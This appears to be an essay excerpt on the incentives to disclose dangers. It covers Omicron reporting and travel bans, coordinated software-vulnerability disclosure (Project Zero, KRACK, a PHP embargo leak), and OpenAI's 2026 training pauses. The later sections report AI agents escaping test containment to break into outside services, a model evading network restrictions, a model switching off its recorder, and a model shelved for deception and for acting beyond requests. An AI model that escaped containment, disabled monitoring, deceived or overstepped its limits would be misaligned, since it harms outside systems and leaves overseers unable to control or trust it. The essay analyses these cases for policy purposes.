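South Africa had been recording only 100 to 200 new cases a day when infections began to rise around Pretoria in mid-November. In many of the positive samples, a widely used test that looks for several of the virus's genes failed to find the one for the spike protein. The Alpha variant had caused the same failure a year earlier, but Alpha was rare in South Africa. According to *Leveraging South African HIV research to define SARS‐CoV‐2 immunity*, a private company, Lancet Laboratories, alerted the National Institute for Communicable Diseases. Scientists then sequenced eight of the samples.

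By November 19 they knew that all eight belonged to a new lineage (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022, *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa*). They soon found it in 29 of 32 routine samples from across Gauteng, the province that contains Pretoria and Johannesburg. Meanwhile, a laboratory in Botswana had found an unusual set of mutations in virus samples from four foreign visitors on a diplomatic mission. Scientists there told the health ministry on November 22 and posted the sequences in an international database the next day, which showed that the Botswana samples belonged to the same lineage. South Africa's health minister announced the variant to the public on November 25.

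The warning gave other countries time to prepare. Omicron had more than 30 changes in its spike protein, and laboratories elsewhere could start testing vaccines against them at once. England confirmed its first case on November 27. *Enhancing epidemiological surveillance of the emergence of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant* (Blomquist, Bridgen and colleagues, 2022) describes how health officials there could follow the variant's spread through the same failed gene test. On December 8 the British government advised people in England to work from home, and by the middle of the month it had sped up booster vaccinations.

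Even a few days' delay mattered. Viana and colleagues estimate that infections in Gauteng doubled about every 2.8 days. At that rate, a country that learned of Omicron a week later would have begun its response with more than five times as many infections.

South Africa's report led to "an immediate and almost complete stop" of its international travel, according to *Investigation of an international water polo tournament in Czechia*. Tulio de Oliveira, one of the scientists behind the discovery, warned that with so few planes arriving, his laboratories could run out of the chemicals they used to track the variant. The bans also hit tourism just before the December holidays. Their total harm is hard to separate from that of Omicron, which would have kept some visitors away anyway.

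Neighboring countries suffered too. Britain's restrictions covered 11 African countries. When Britain announced them, scientists had posted Omicron sequences from only four countries worldwide, so at least seven of the 11 faced restrictions even though no Omicron sequences had been posted from them.

### How much the bans slowed Omicron

The best evidence comes from England. *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* (Tsui, McCrone and colleagues, 2023) compared 115,622 Omicron genomes from around the world to estimate when each English chain of infection began. It found about 6,500 separate arrivals, most of which led to no detectable further spread. The eight largest chains accounted for more than 60 percent of the English genomes, and six of those eight had probably begun before the restrictions. Three may have begun before November 15, when a private laboratory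 in South Africa first noticed the failing tests, so even a ban that day could have come too late to prevent them.

Infected arrivals kept increasing during the ban because by early December Omicron was also reaching England from many other countries. There are also signs that more infected people arrived in the few days between the first reports and the restrictions, perhaps because travelers hurried to get in.

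Tsui and colleagues did not try to measure how many infections the restrictions prevented, and the bans may have delayed the epidemic slightly. If infections doubled every three days, a ban that blocked nine out of ten infected travelers from the beginning would have delayed the epidemic by about ten days. The real delay was probably much shorter, because the largest chains of transmission were already growing in England.

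Results from Iraq are similar. *Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions* found that Iraq's restrictions did not delay the arrival of new variants. Delta, for example, seems to have come through neighboring countries as well as directly from India.

The bans therefore did little for the countries that imposed them, while making it more expensive to be the country that raises the alarm.

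### When hiding an outbreak pays

Peru learned how expensive that can be in 1991, when it reported an outbreak of cholera and its neighbors banned its food. It lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic itself cost in health care and lost work. Laxminarayan and Malani (2006) use this case in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, where they model a government deciding whether to report. Reporting brings trade and travel restrictions, but also medical help that makes a full epidemic less likely. A self-interested government reports if:

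S ≤ Δp × E

Here S is the harm from the restrictions, Δp is how much foreign help lowers the chance of an epidemic, and E is the harm an epidemic would do to the country.

Suppose the restrictions would cost $10 billion. Help would lower the chance of an epidemic from 50 to 30 percent, and an epidemic would cost the country $30 billion, so the help is worth $6 billion. The government would lose $4 billion by reporting, so it keeps quiet, even if an early warning would save the rest of the world $100 billion.

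Compensation of $5 billion would persuade South Africa's government to report the variant, and the rest of the world would still keep 95 percent of the gain from the warning. A promise to halve travel restrictions would also work if the government believed it. But once the report is public, other countries have the warning, and their governments face nervous voters and have little reason to keep the promise.

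A government also gains less from silence if other countries might impose restrictions on mere suspicion. If they would impose the same restrictions half the time, a silent government already expects to lose $5 billion. Reporting then adds only $5 billion to its expected losses, which is less than the help is worth. Laxminarayan and Malani call such restrictions preemptive sanctions and argue that they encourage reporting. By that logic, the ban on South Africa's neighbors gave them less reason to hide their own cases, though it may also have given them a reason to wish that South Africa had kept quiet.

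South Africa could probably have hidden Omicron for only a few days, because Botswana had posted sequences of the variant and a laboratory in Hong Kong had found it in a traveler from South Africa. South Africa's openness is therefore weak evidence that a government would report an outbreak it could keep hidden.

Governments can also avoid discovering outbreaks by not testing for them. In the model, a country that expects to lose by reporting has less reason to pay for testing, and if outsiders fund its laboratories on condition that they see the results, it may cut its own spending. False alarms further weaken the incentive to test, because they bring restrictions as well as unneeded medical help. Punishing a country for hiding an outbreak does little good, because by the time others find out, it is already suffering an epidemic and its trade has collapsed.

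### Whether governments really hold back

The clearest measurements involve meningitis, not Covid. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to get vaccinated. The vaccine cost $55, and Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travelers from countries where the disease was common, so a government that reported cases could make the trip harder for its citizens. The incentive reversed in 1996, when an international program began supplying subsidized vaccine to countries that reported an epidemic.

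*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) followed 54 African countries through both changes. Each year under the Saudi rules, about 5 percent more of the countries, or nearly three, stopped reporting any meningitis than under the earlier trend. Once access to vaccine depended on reporting, the trend was 6.2 percentage points a year better than before the Saudi rules. Measles reports showed no similar swings, which suggests that the cause was specific to meningitis. The drop in reporting was largest outside the "meningitis belt", where countries could believably claim to have no cases.

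The evidence for the reward is stronger than that for the penalty. With measles as a comparison, the fall under the Saudi rules shrank to 3.4 points a year and was only marginally significant, while the later rise remained clear. The WHO also improved its reporting methods when the vaccine program began. But that should have helped most inside the meningitis belt, and the largest rise came outside it.

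*Concealing Disease* (Worsnop, 2019) examines trade and travel barriers by analyzing how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. It found that delays came from unwillingness to report, and not only from weak laboratories. Field epidemiologists surveyed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) described shortages of staff and diagnostic equipment as well as political obstacles.

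Ge (2025), in *Empowered by Information*, studied what happens when outbreaks become harder to conceal. In November 2002 the WHO picked up early signs of SARS in southern China, but it could not warn its members without China's consent. It issued its first global alert in March 2003. New rules that took effect in 2007 let it publish without waiting for a country to confirm an outbreak. Ge compared outbreak reports before and after this change and found an increase among countries politically distant from the United States and its allies.

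Ge argues that well-connected countries had less to fear from reporting an outbreak. Closing the border would hurt their partners too, so those partners tend to send help instead. Isolated countries face closed borders and get little help, so they had more reason to hide outbreaks. But the 2007 rules also changed several other things, so the power to publish may not be the only cause.

### What changed after Omicron

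International health law has long rested on a bargain in which countries report outbreaks early and others avoid needless restrictions. The International Health Regulations already included this bargain when South Africa reported Omicron. They oblige countries to report serious events to the WHO within 24 hours, according to Think Global Health, but their protection against needless restrictions is much weaker. Even the WHO's warnings can lead to border closures. *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop et al., 2022) found that more countries restricted their borders when the WHO declared Covid an emergency and later a pandemic.

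Governments amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, called a pandemic emergency, and a mechanism to help countries find money for preparedness. Neither compensates a country for the trade it loses by reporting an outbreak.

In May 2025 the WHO's members also adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty. It cannot take effect until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens. The annex would require countries to share samples and genetic data quickly, and would give them fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System Implementing the Equal Footing Requirement* (2026) argues that if the annex requires countries to share pathogens, it must also require companies to share the benefits.

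Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and got another year. By July they had two rival designs, one from a group of African countries and one from the European Union. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, explains that both include binding contracts but differ on where to keep samples and data and when the duty to share benefits should begin. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that a September round ended without consensus, even on what a country must do when it detects a pathogen. In November the members again promised to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

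Even a finished annex might do little for the first country to report. In the meningitis program, a country had to report to get the vaccine. If the new system instead distributes vaccines according to need, a country that reports will get no more than one that waits for a neighbor to report. Vaccines also arrive months after other countries suspend flights.

*Disease Outbreak Disclosure and Trade in Goods* (Foster, 2021) addresses the problem more directly by proposing that the WHO and the World Trade Organization jointly investigate trade bans that follow a report. An inquiry might at least embarrass a government whose ban had no scientific basis. As of December 2026, a country in South Africa's position would have a clear duty to report but almost no protection from the consequences.

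### When a developer reports on itself

The head of safety faces a similar choice about whether to publish her finding that the model switches off its recorder. If she does, customers may leave for rivals whose models probably do the same thing, just as travelers who could no longer fly in from Johannesburg could still arrive from cities where Omicron was spreading unnoticed. Her team found the problem only because it ran the test into a third day. If the company loses sales because it published the result, other developers may conclude that two days of testing is enough.

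Laxminarayan and Malani mention a legal debate about companies whose employees break the law. Companies will report fewer of these crimes if reporting leads to punishment, and one remedy is to lower the penalty for those that come forward. A regulator could do the same for AI developers, but it has more control over fines than over how customers react, and developers may worry more about their customers.

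Outside testing could make staying silent about a flaw worse for a developer. Suppose four developers privately know that the chance of a serious flaw in their models is 10, 20, 40 and 70 percent, while customers know only the average, 35 percent. The companies at 10 and 20 percent gain by letting a trusted tester in. Customers then estimate the other two at 55 percent, so the company at 40 percent also gains by being tested, which leaves the company at 70 percent conspicuous as the only one untested. Laxminarayan and Malani proposed the WHO as the trusted tester. This approach depends on a test that reliably finds the flaw, which would be difficult for any current test of an AI model.

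The comparison is weakest on blame. A developer builds its own model, profits from it and can withdraw it, whereas South Africa did not create Omicron and its scientists could not recall it. Customers who leave a developer after a disclosure may therefore be making a sensible decision, and protecting the company from every consequence would reward carelessness. A good rule would punish a developer less for a flaw it reports than for the same flaw when somebody else finds it.

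A developer can also hide a problem more easily than South Africa could have hidden Omicron. Other laboratories found the variant within days, but outsiders may be unable to examine an unreleased model, and a flaw in it may stay hidden until it causes damage. A threat to publish, like the deadlines that software researchers set for vendors, works only if someone outside the company already knows about the flaw.

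Ge's argument about well-connected countries suggests that a developer whose customers depend on it heavily can disclose more safely than a small one, because leaving would hurt the customers too. The head of safety's company may not have such customers, but it can still publish the test with the result, so customers can ask every other developer how its model did.

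## Software: publishing a flaw when the vendor does not answer

A researcher who finds a security flaw in a program can tell only the vendor, the company that makes the program. If the vendor writes a patch to fix the flaw, most users can install it before attackers learn about the problem. If the vendor ignores the report, the flaw stays open to anyone else who finds it. The researcher can instead publish the flaw at once. Users can then protect themselves, if only by switching the program off, but attackers also learn about the flaw before a patch exists.

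Many researchers now choose a middle course called coordinated disclosure. They tell the vendor about the flaw privately and keep it secret while the vendor works on a patch. Often they set a date in advance when they will publish, even if the patch isn't ready.

### What a deadline changes

If the researcher sets no deadline, a vendor can block publication by not answering, because the researcher can always find a reason to wait another week. A deadline makes publication the default, so a vendor that wants more time has to reply.

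Suppose a vendor would spend $200,000 to fix a flaw. If the flaw stays secret, there is a 5 percent chance that attackers find and exploit it, which would cost the vendor $1 million and its customers $10 million. The vendor expects to lose only $50,000 by leaving the flaw alone, so it does nothing, although it and its customers together expect to lose $550,000. Now suppose that publishing the flaw without a patch would raise the chance of an attack to 50 percent. Faced with a deadline for publication, the vendor expects to lose $500,000 by doing nothing, so it writes the patch.

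But the vendor has to believe that the researcher will publish. If the deadline arrives without a patch, publishing raises the customers' expected loss from $500,000 to $5 million. A researcher who cares about them will be tempted to wait, and a vendor that expects this can ignore the deadline. Someone who reports a single flaw can't easily make the threat credible, but a team that reports hundreds has a reason to keep its word, because backing down once would encourage every other vendor to ask for more time.

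### Project Zero's 90 days

Google set up such a team, Project Zero, in July 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, including its own and its rivals'. CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, had used a default deadline of 45 days since 2000. Project Zero allowed twice as long but was unusually strict about enforcing it. Under its current policy (Google Project Zero, 2019, updated several times since), the team publishes a flaw after 90 days if users still have no fix. If they get one sooner, it publishes 30 days after the fix, to give them time to install it.

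The team's strictness soon led to a dispute with Microsoft. On January 11, 2015, the team published a Windows flaw two days before the patch was due. Microsoft, which had asked the team to wait, complained that customers might suffer for the sake of a "gotcha". The same month, the team published three flaws in Apple's Mac software days before Apple fixed them.

The January 11 publication is hard to defend on its own, since waiting two more days would have protected Windows users with almost no downside. Its only real justification is its effect on later deadlines. In February, Google began to allow up to 14 extra days when a vendor had already scheduled a patch, apparently because it saw that a less rigid rule could keep most of this effect. The rule also sets a much shorter deadline of seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

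The team has occasionally waited far longer. In June 2017 it reported the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, which affected processors from several makers. They became public 216 days later, six days earlier than planned, because outsiders had begun to work out what the industry was fixing.

By the end of July 2019, vendors had met Project Zero's deadline for 95.8 percent of the flaws it reported, but that doesn't show how many they would have fixed as quickly without a deadline. Better evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora and colleagues. They used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws, and estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 2 percent chance of finishing a patch on any given day, disclosure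 would raise it to about 5 percent and cut the typical wait from 34 days to 14. They measured the effect of publishing a flaw, not of threatening to, and people don't choose at random which flaws to publish. Still, the result fits the idea that vendors work faster under public scrutiny.

In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial in which it announces that it has reported a flaw within about a week of doing so, which makes a vendor's silence visible much earlier. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, lists what the notice contains (the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline) and says he has mixed feelings about the change. Willis (2025), who announced the change for Project Zero, explained that a chip maker's patch protects nobody until the companies that build products with the chip pass it on and their customers install it. An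 early notice gives those companies a reason to ask the chip maker what is coming. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed several flaws reported to Apple on October 30, with deadlines on January 28.

### OpenBSD fixes KRACK early

When a flaw affects many vendors, they usually agree to an embargo, which keeps the flaw secret until a common date. They do this because anyone can compare the patched program with the old one and see what changed, so the first vendor to release a patch may reveal the flaw and endanger the other vendors' customers.

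In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, a Belgian researcher, found a weakness, later known as KRACK, in the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. On July 15 he told the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, and sent them a suggested fix. He planned to publish around the end of August. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, objected to the delay. *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability* (Cuza, 2017) quotes Vanhoef's account, in which de Raadt wrote that when a volunteer writes a fix and "has to sit on it for a month, that is very discouraging". Vanhoef let OpenBSD release the patch without explaining what it was for.

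Vanhoef then realized the weakness was in the standard itself, not just in the products he had tested, and brought in CERT/CC, which notified a much larger group of vendors on August 28. OpenBSD released its patch on August 30, and the public learned of the flaw on October 16.

Vanhoef later called his permission a bad decision, because others might have found the flaw by studying the patch. OpenBSD's defenders saw no breach. Fichtner (2017), in *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability*, pointed out that August 30 matched the original date, and doubted that keeping to an agreed date counted as a compromise.

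Both accounts can be true. OpenBSD did what Vanhoef had allowed, but by August 30 many more vendors needed time, and its patch gave attackers a possible clue 47 days before the announcement. Apparently nobody used it, as the Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry's trade body, said on October 16 that it had no evidence of malicious attacks. That is reassuring, but it doesn't make the risk worth taking for the sake of the developers' morale.

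Vanhoef decided to tell OpenBSD about future flaws closer to the end of an embargo. Unlike the travel bans that followed South Africa's report of Omicron, this penalty discourages the conduct that created the risk. It was also easy to impose, because a discoverer chooses whom to tell and when. OpenBSD's users lose little if its developers still have time to write a patch.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

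A much larger embargo, on two flaws in PHP, broke in 2026. PHP is the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, and the flaws could let a stranger run programs on somebody else's server.

PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a flaw whose first signs PHP's own developers had seen in 2024. The security team had several possible fixes, each with drawbacks, and needed a consensus to choose one. Nobody had shown that an attack was possible, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure", and the team has begun moving to majority decisions. The consensus rule, which let any member block a decision, had produced the opposite of the unilateralist's curse. The team also had no deadline from an outside reporter, because a developer working for the foundation had found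 the problem.

On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif showed that an attack was possible. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) recounts that the security team agreed the danger was real once it saw Calif's demonstration. The fix became the foundation's top priority two years after the first signs.

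PHP's developers publish source code, but most people get PHP through systems such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, so those distributors needed the patch early. Close to 100 vendors joined the embargo. Including more vendors protected more websites, but it also added people who could end the secrecy. If each of 100 vendors has an independent 1 percent chance of breaking the embargo, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent.

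PHP had planned the release for Thursday, October 22. On Tuesday, an anonymous forum post and screenshots of an attack tool began to spread. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, blames several parties that chose not to wait, including the security firm watchTowr, which publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. But Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a forum user who leaked the news had not known about the embargo. PHP moved the release up to 14:00 UTC on Wednesday.

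The software company Chainguard waited even less, publishing patched versions at 07:41 that morning. Barnes (2026) describes the dispute in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* and sides against the company. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other vendors had confirmed attacks, that much was already public, and that disclosure guidelines allow early release once attacks begin. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that vendors had seen only people probing for the flaw, and that Chainguard had acted "unilaterally without any communication with the PHP team". Lorenc says he notified the disclosure group immediately.

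Part of the dispute is about what counts as an attack. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, but an attempt can fail, and the foundation knew of no working attack when it released the patches. Barnes objects that someone is always probing, so no embargo would last if probing were enough to end it. He is right about the rule, but Chainguard's decision probably did little damage. News of the flaws had been circulating for more than 16 hours when Chainguard published, and the official release was about six hours away. For the same reasons, publishing early could add little protection.

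*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21 as a precaution. By October 30, the world had largely escaped the expected wave of break-ins, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). Weeks of quiet preparation probably helped, as did the alarm after the leak, which made website owners update quickly, but nobody can tell how much each contributed.

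Lorenc's account also shows a more lasting risk, that a vague tip can be enough for others to find a flaw. On October 16, one of the original researchers told Chainguard only that something was coming in PHP. That night, the company found the same problem using its own tools and an AI model with a basic prompt. Project Zero's early notices reveal at least as much as that tip.

Secrecy lasts only until somebody else finds the flaw. If outsiders have a 1 percent chance of finding it each week, they have a 12 percent chance of finding it within 13 weeks, or about 90 days. At 10 percent a week, the chance is 75 percent. As AI makes searching for flaws easier, a 90-day silence protects fewer people.

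### A weakness with no vendor

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, 2026, were harder to handle because no vendor could patch them. The two companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. Every bank, browser maker and government that relies on the affected methods has to replace them or wait for a supplier to do it.

NIST, the US standards agency, has published replacement standards that are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. But switching to them can take years, which is a good reason for the companies to withhold their methods for longer than 90 days.

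The US government, which the companies had told first, issued the first public warning. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two notices from December 2. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat, while in the other the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The two statements may be compatible, since a weakness can endanger state secrets long before it affects online shopping, but readers didn't have the details to check.

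Even people with a lot at stake could not tell whether they were exposed. For example, the proof that a bitcoin owner has authorized a payment depends on a branch of mathematics that the companies neither named nor ruled out.

The companies also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries and set no date for publishing the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long officials knew about the cryptographic weaknesses or whether those officials caused any delay, though they can look up how long Apple has had a report from Project Zero. The companies' own target of switching in the first half of 2027 puts some pressure on others, but nothing happens to an organization that misses it.

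Their secrecy may not last either. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, and they acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. Rivals can also learn from the announcement that such a search can succeed. Giving the warning was still sensible, because organizations that don't know about a danger have little reason to hurry. But it also makes switching quickly more important.

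Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it used Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected organizations, to find weaknesses in a proposed signature scheme and in a reduced version of a common cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both attacks in detail. There was little reason for secrecy, since neither attack affected any system in use and nobody was waiting for a patch.

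### Setting a deadline for a flaw in an AI model

Project Zero's deadlines work because the team knows whom to tell, the vendor can usually fix the flaw, and the two will deal with each other again. A flaw in how an AI model behaves only partly meets these conditions.

When a flaw is in one company's model, it is easy to know whom to tell. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models and reported what they found, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic's testers found two of OpenAI's general-purpose models more vulnerable to misuse, but rated OpenAI's o3 model better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own. The choice is harder for the head of safety whose model switched off its recorder. If that habit comes from training methods that every developer uses, she has to write to all of them.

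It is also harder to tell when an AI developer has fixed a flaw, because retraining may only make a bad behavior rarer, whereas a software patch can close a particular hole. Suppose a rival says its model now switches off the recorder in fewer than one run in 1,000. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the rival would need about 3,000 runs without a single failure, and each run might have to last three days, since the problem in her test appeared only on the third day. A better demand is that each developer move the recorder to a machine the model can't reach, which engineers can do in days and an outside auditor can confirm.

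The last condition holds best. Frontier developers keep facing the same few rivals, so a developer that sets deadlines and keeps them can build a reputation, as Project Zero did. Its rivals may suspect it of trying to embarrass them, as Microsoft suspected Google, but it can respond by publishing its rule in advance and applying it to its own models too. Because its own model has the same flaw, publication would also hurt the developer, which makes its threat to publish look less like a trick.

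Her release date is three weeks away, so 90 days is too long to wait. She could write to the four companies again, attach the test, and say that in two weeks she will publish the test and the result, but no instructions for escaping a recorder. The PHP team's experience suggests that a demonstration will get more attention than a description of the danger. A deadline can't force a rival to change its model, but it gives any company that has run the test and thinks publication would do harm a strong reason to tell her before the date, which makes silence more informative.

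## AI: OpenAI halts training runs, 2026

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It feared that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news, so it published only a small version at first and released larger ones in stages. In August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay kept a model of that size from the public for about six months. Nobody can show that this prevented any harm, but it gave researchers time to study the smaller versions and made staged release a familiar option for other developers.

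In 2026, OpenAI went further and stopped some of the training itself.

### The July break-in and the two-week halt

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when a group of AI agents got out of the test environment. They entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services. Amodei later told every leading company to treat this incident as its own. An unnamed research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI has since deactivated the research model, Fortune (2026) reported.

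Immediately afterward, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited arrangement fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume.

It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In this stage, which follows pretraining, a model attempts many tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, even if that behavior is cheating.

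OpenAI announced the halt on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), apparently after the halt had ended, though its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued, and OpenAI mentioned no halt to pretraining. It restarted the large run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some small experimental runs on September 1. OpenAI never said when the hold on the large run began, so outsiders can't tell how long it lasted.

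According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), this was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million, not including the cost of delayed training.

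OpenAI also began monitoring its models much more closely, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Over a year, that equals about ten weeks of running them, so the monitoring could easily cost more than the two-week halt.

Two weeks is about 15 percent of the 93-day gap that Raschka measured between the best closed and open models. But OpenAI's closest rivals also sell closed models, and OpenAI may have had no lead over them.

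### Astra, slowed and then released

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is at this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The level comes from the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's own rules for dangerous abilities. Those rules require safeguards during a Critical model's development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

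OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Testing continued, and the company prioritized moving safety research to more isolated computers. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, Axios reported. On August 18, a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting.

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The model came out two days later as GPT-6 Astra, first for a limited set of organizations and then for paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The release came 27 days after the August 7 announcement, but the length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI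 had not previously given a release date.

### A second escape and a canceled model

Within three weeks, another model got past OpenAI's controls. On September 20, a research model was training with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It found a gap in the network restrictions and sent a research question to a chatbot outside the company. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody ended the run by hand until two and a half hours later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

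OpenAI then paused more than it had in August. It stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it stopped running them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system with further simulated attacks. OpenAI gave no end date.

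Less capable models and products already on sale were apparently unaffected. OpenAI gave no figure for the cost, but it decided to start a new run rather than resume training the model that had escaped, so it lost at least part of what it had spent on the first run. On October 23, it said it would no longer give frontier models any internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

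On September 28, OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, reported that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, wrote that the expected improvement was largest in tasks done without human help, where people are least likely to notice deception.

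This decision stopped one product, and OpenAI gave up whatever that model would have earned. But it kept selling GPT-6 Astra and released two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, over the following weeks.

### Acting without shared standards

Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if "we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", and he presented the August slowdown as keeping that promise. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that it was important to start building tools to coordinate such slowdowns across companies and countries.

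OpenAI halted training without waiting for those tools or threatening to resume if its rivals failed to follow. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were still proposing shared safety standards on November 30. In effect, the company was acting alone by its own standards while asking for shared ones.

Its written policy was less firm. When OpenAI updated the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI did promise, though, to first confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge any adjustment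 publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective.

The clause makes some sense for misuse. If a rival already offers an equally capable hacking model with weak safeguards, attackers can use that one, so OpenAI protects few people by holding back its own. The clause makes much less sense for models that act against their instructions. A careless release by a rival doesn't make OpenAI's agents less likely to break out, and every model that might break out adds to the total risk.

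A clause like this could also discourage a rival from releasing a risky model, much as the American condition of 1985 gave the Soviet Union a reason not to test anti-satellite weapons. The rival would know that OpenAI might relax its own safeguards in response and reduce the rival's advantage. But this works only if the rival would rather both companies be careful than both be careless.

OpenAI kept its largest run on hold until August 28, even though Anthropic had said two weeks earlier that it saw no need to slow down. This doesn't show what OpenAI would do in the situation the clause describes, because a rival can decline to slow down without having released anything dangerous.

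### A shared risk or OpenAI's own fault

The two-week halt looks mostly like a repair. On September 1, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems, though it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The dates fit a repair. If the halt was over by August 18, it began by August 4, before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be at the Critical level. Free-riding was hardly possible, because no rival could fix OpenAI's network for it.

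The company also had selfish reasons to act. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would leave without a pause. On August 10, Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against AI companies that did not act, and TechSpot wondered how much his threat had influenced OpenAI. The threat may have influenced the announcement, but the halt had probably begun by then.

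Slowing Astra was closer to a protective action on a shared risk. OpenAI says Astra had no part in the July break-in, and the people most at risk were those whose systems a stranger might use it to attack. OpenAI delayed its own sales partly to protect them, though it was also following its own rules and would have shared the blame for a disaster. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify because a deceptive model can harm outsiders but is also a bad product.

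A developer that fixes its own fault can still protect other people more than a careful rival that stops work. In the earlier example of one careless developer and four careful ones, the total risk drops from 9.8 to 2 percent if the careless one stops, but barely falls if a careful one does. However, a pause after an accident is a weaker signal to rivals, who can dismiss the problem as specific to that company.

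### What rivals disclosed and changed

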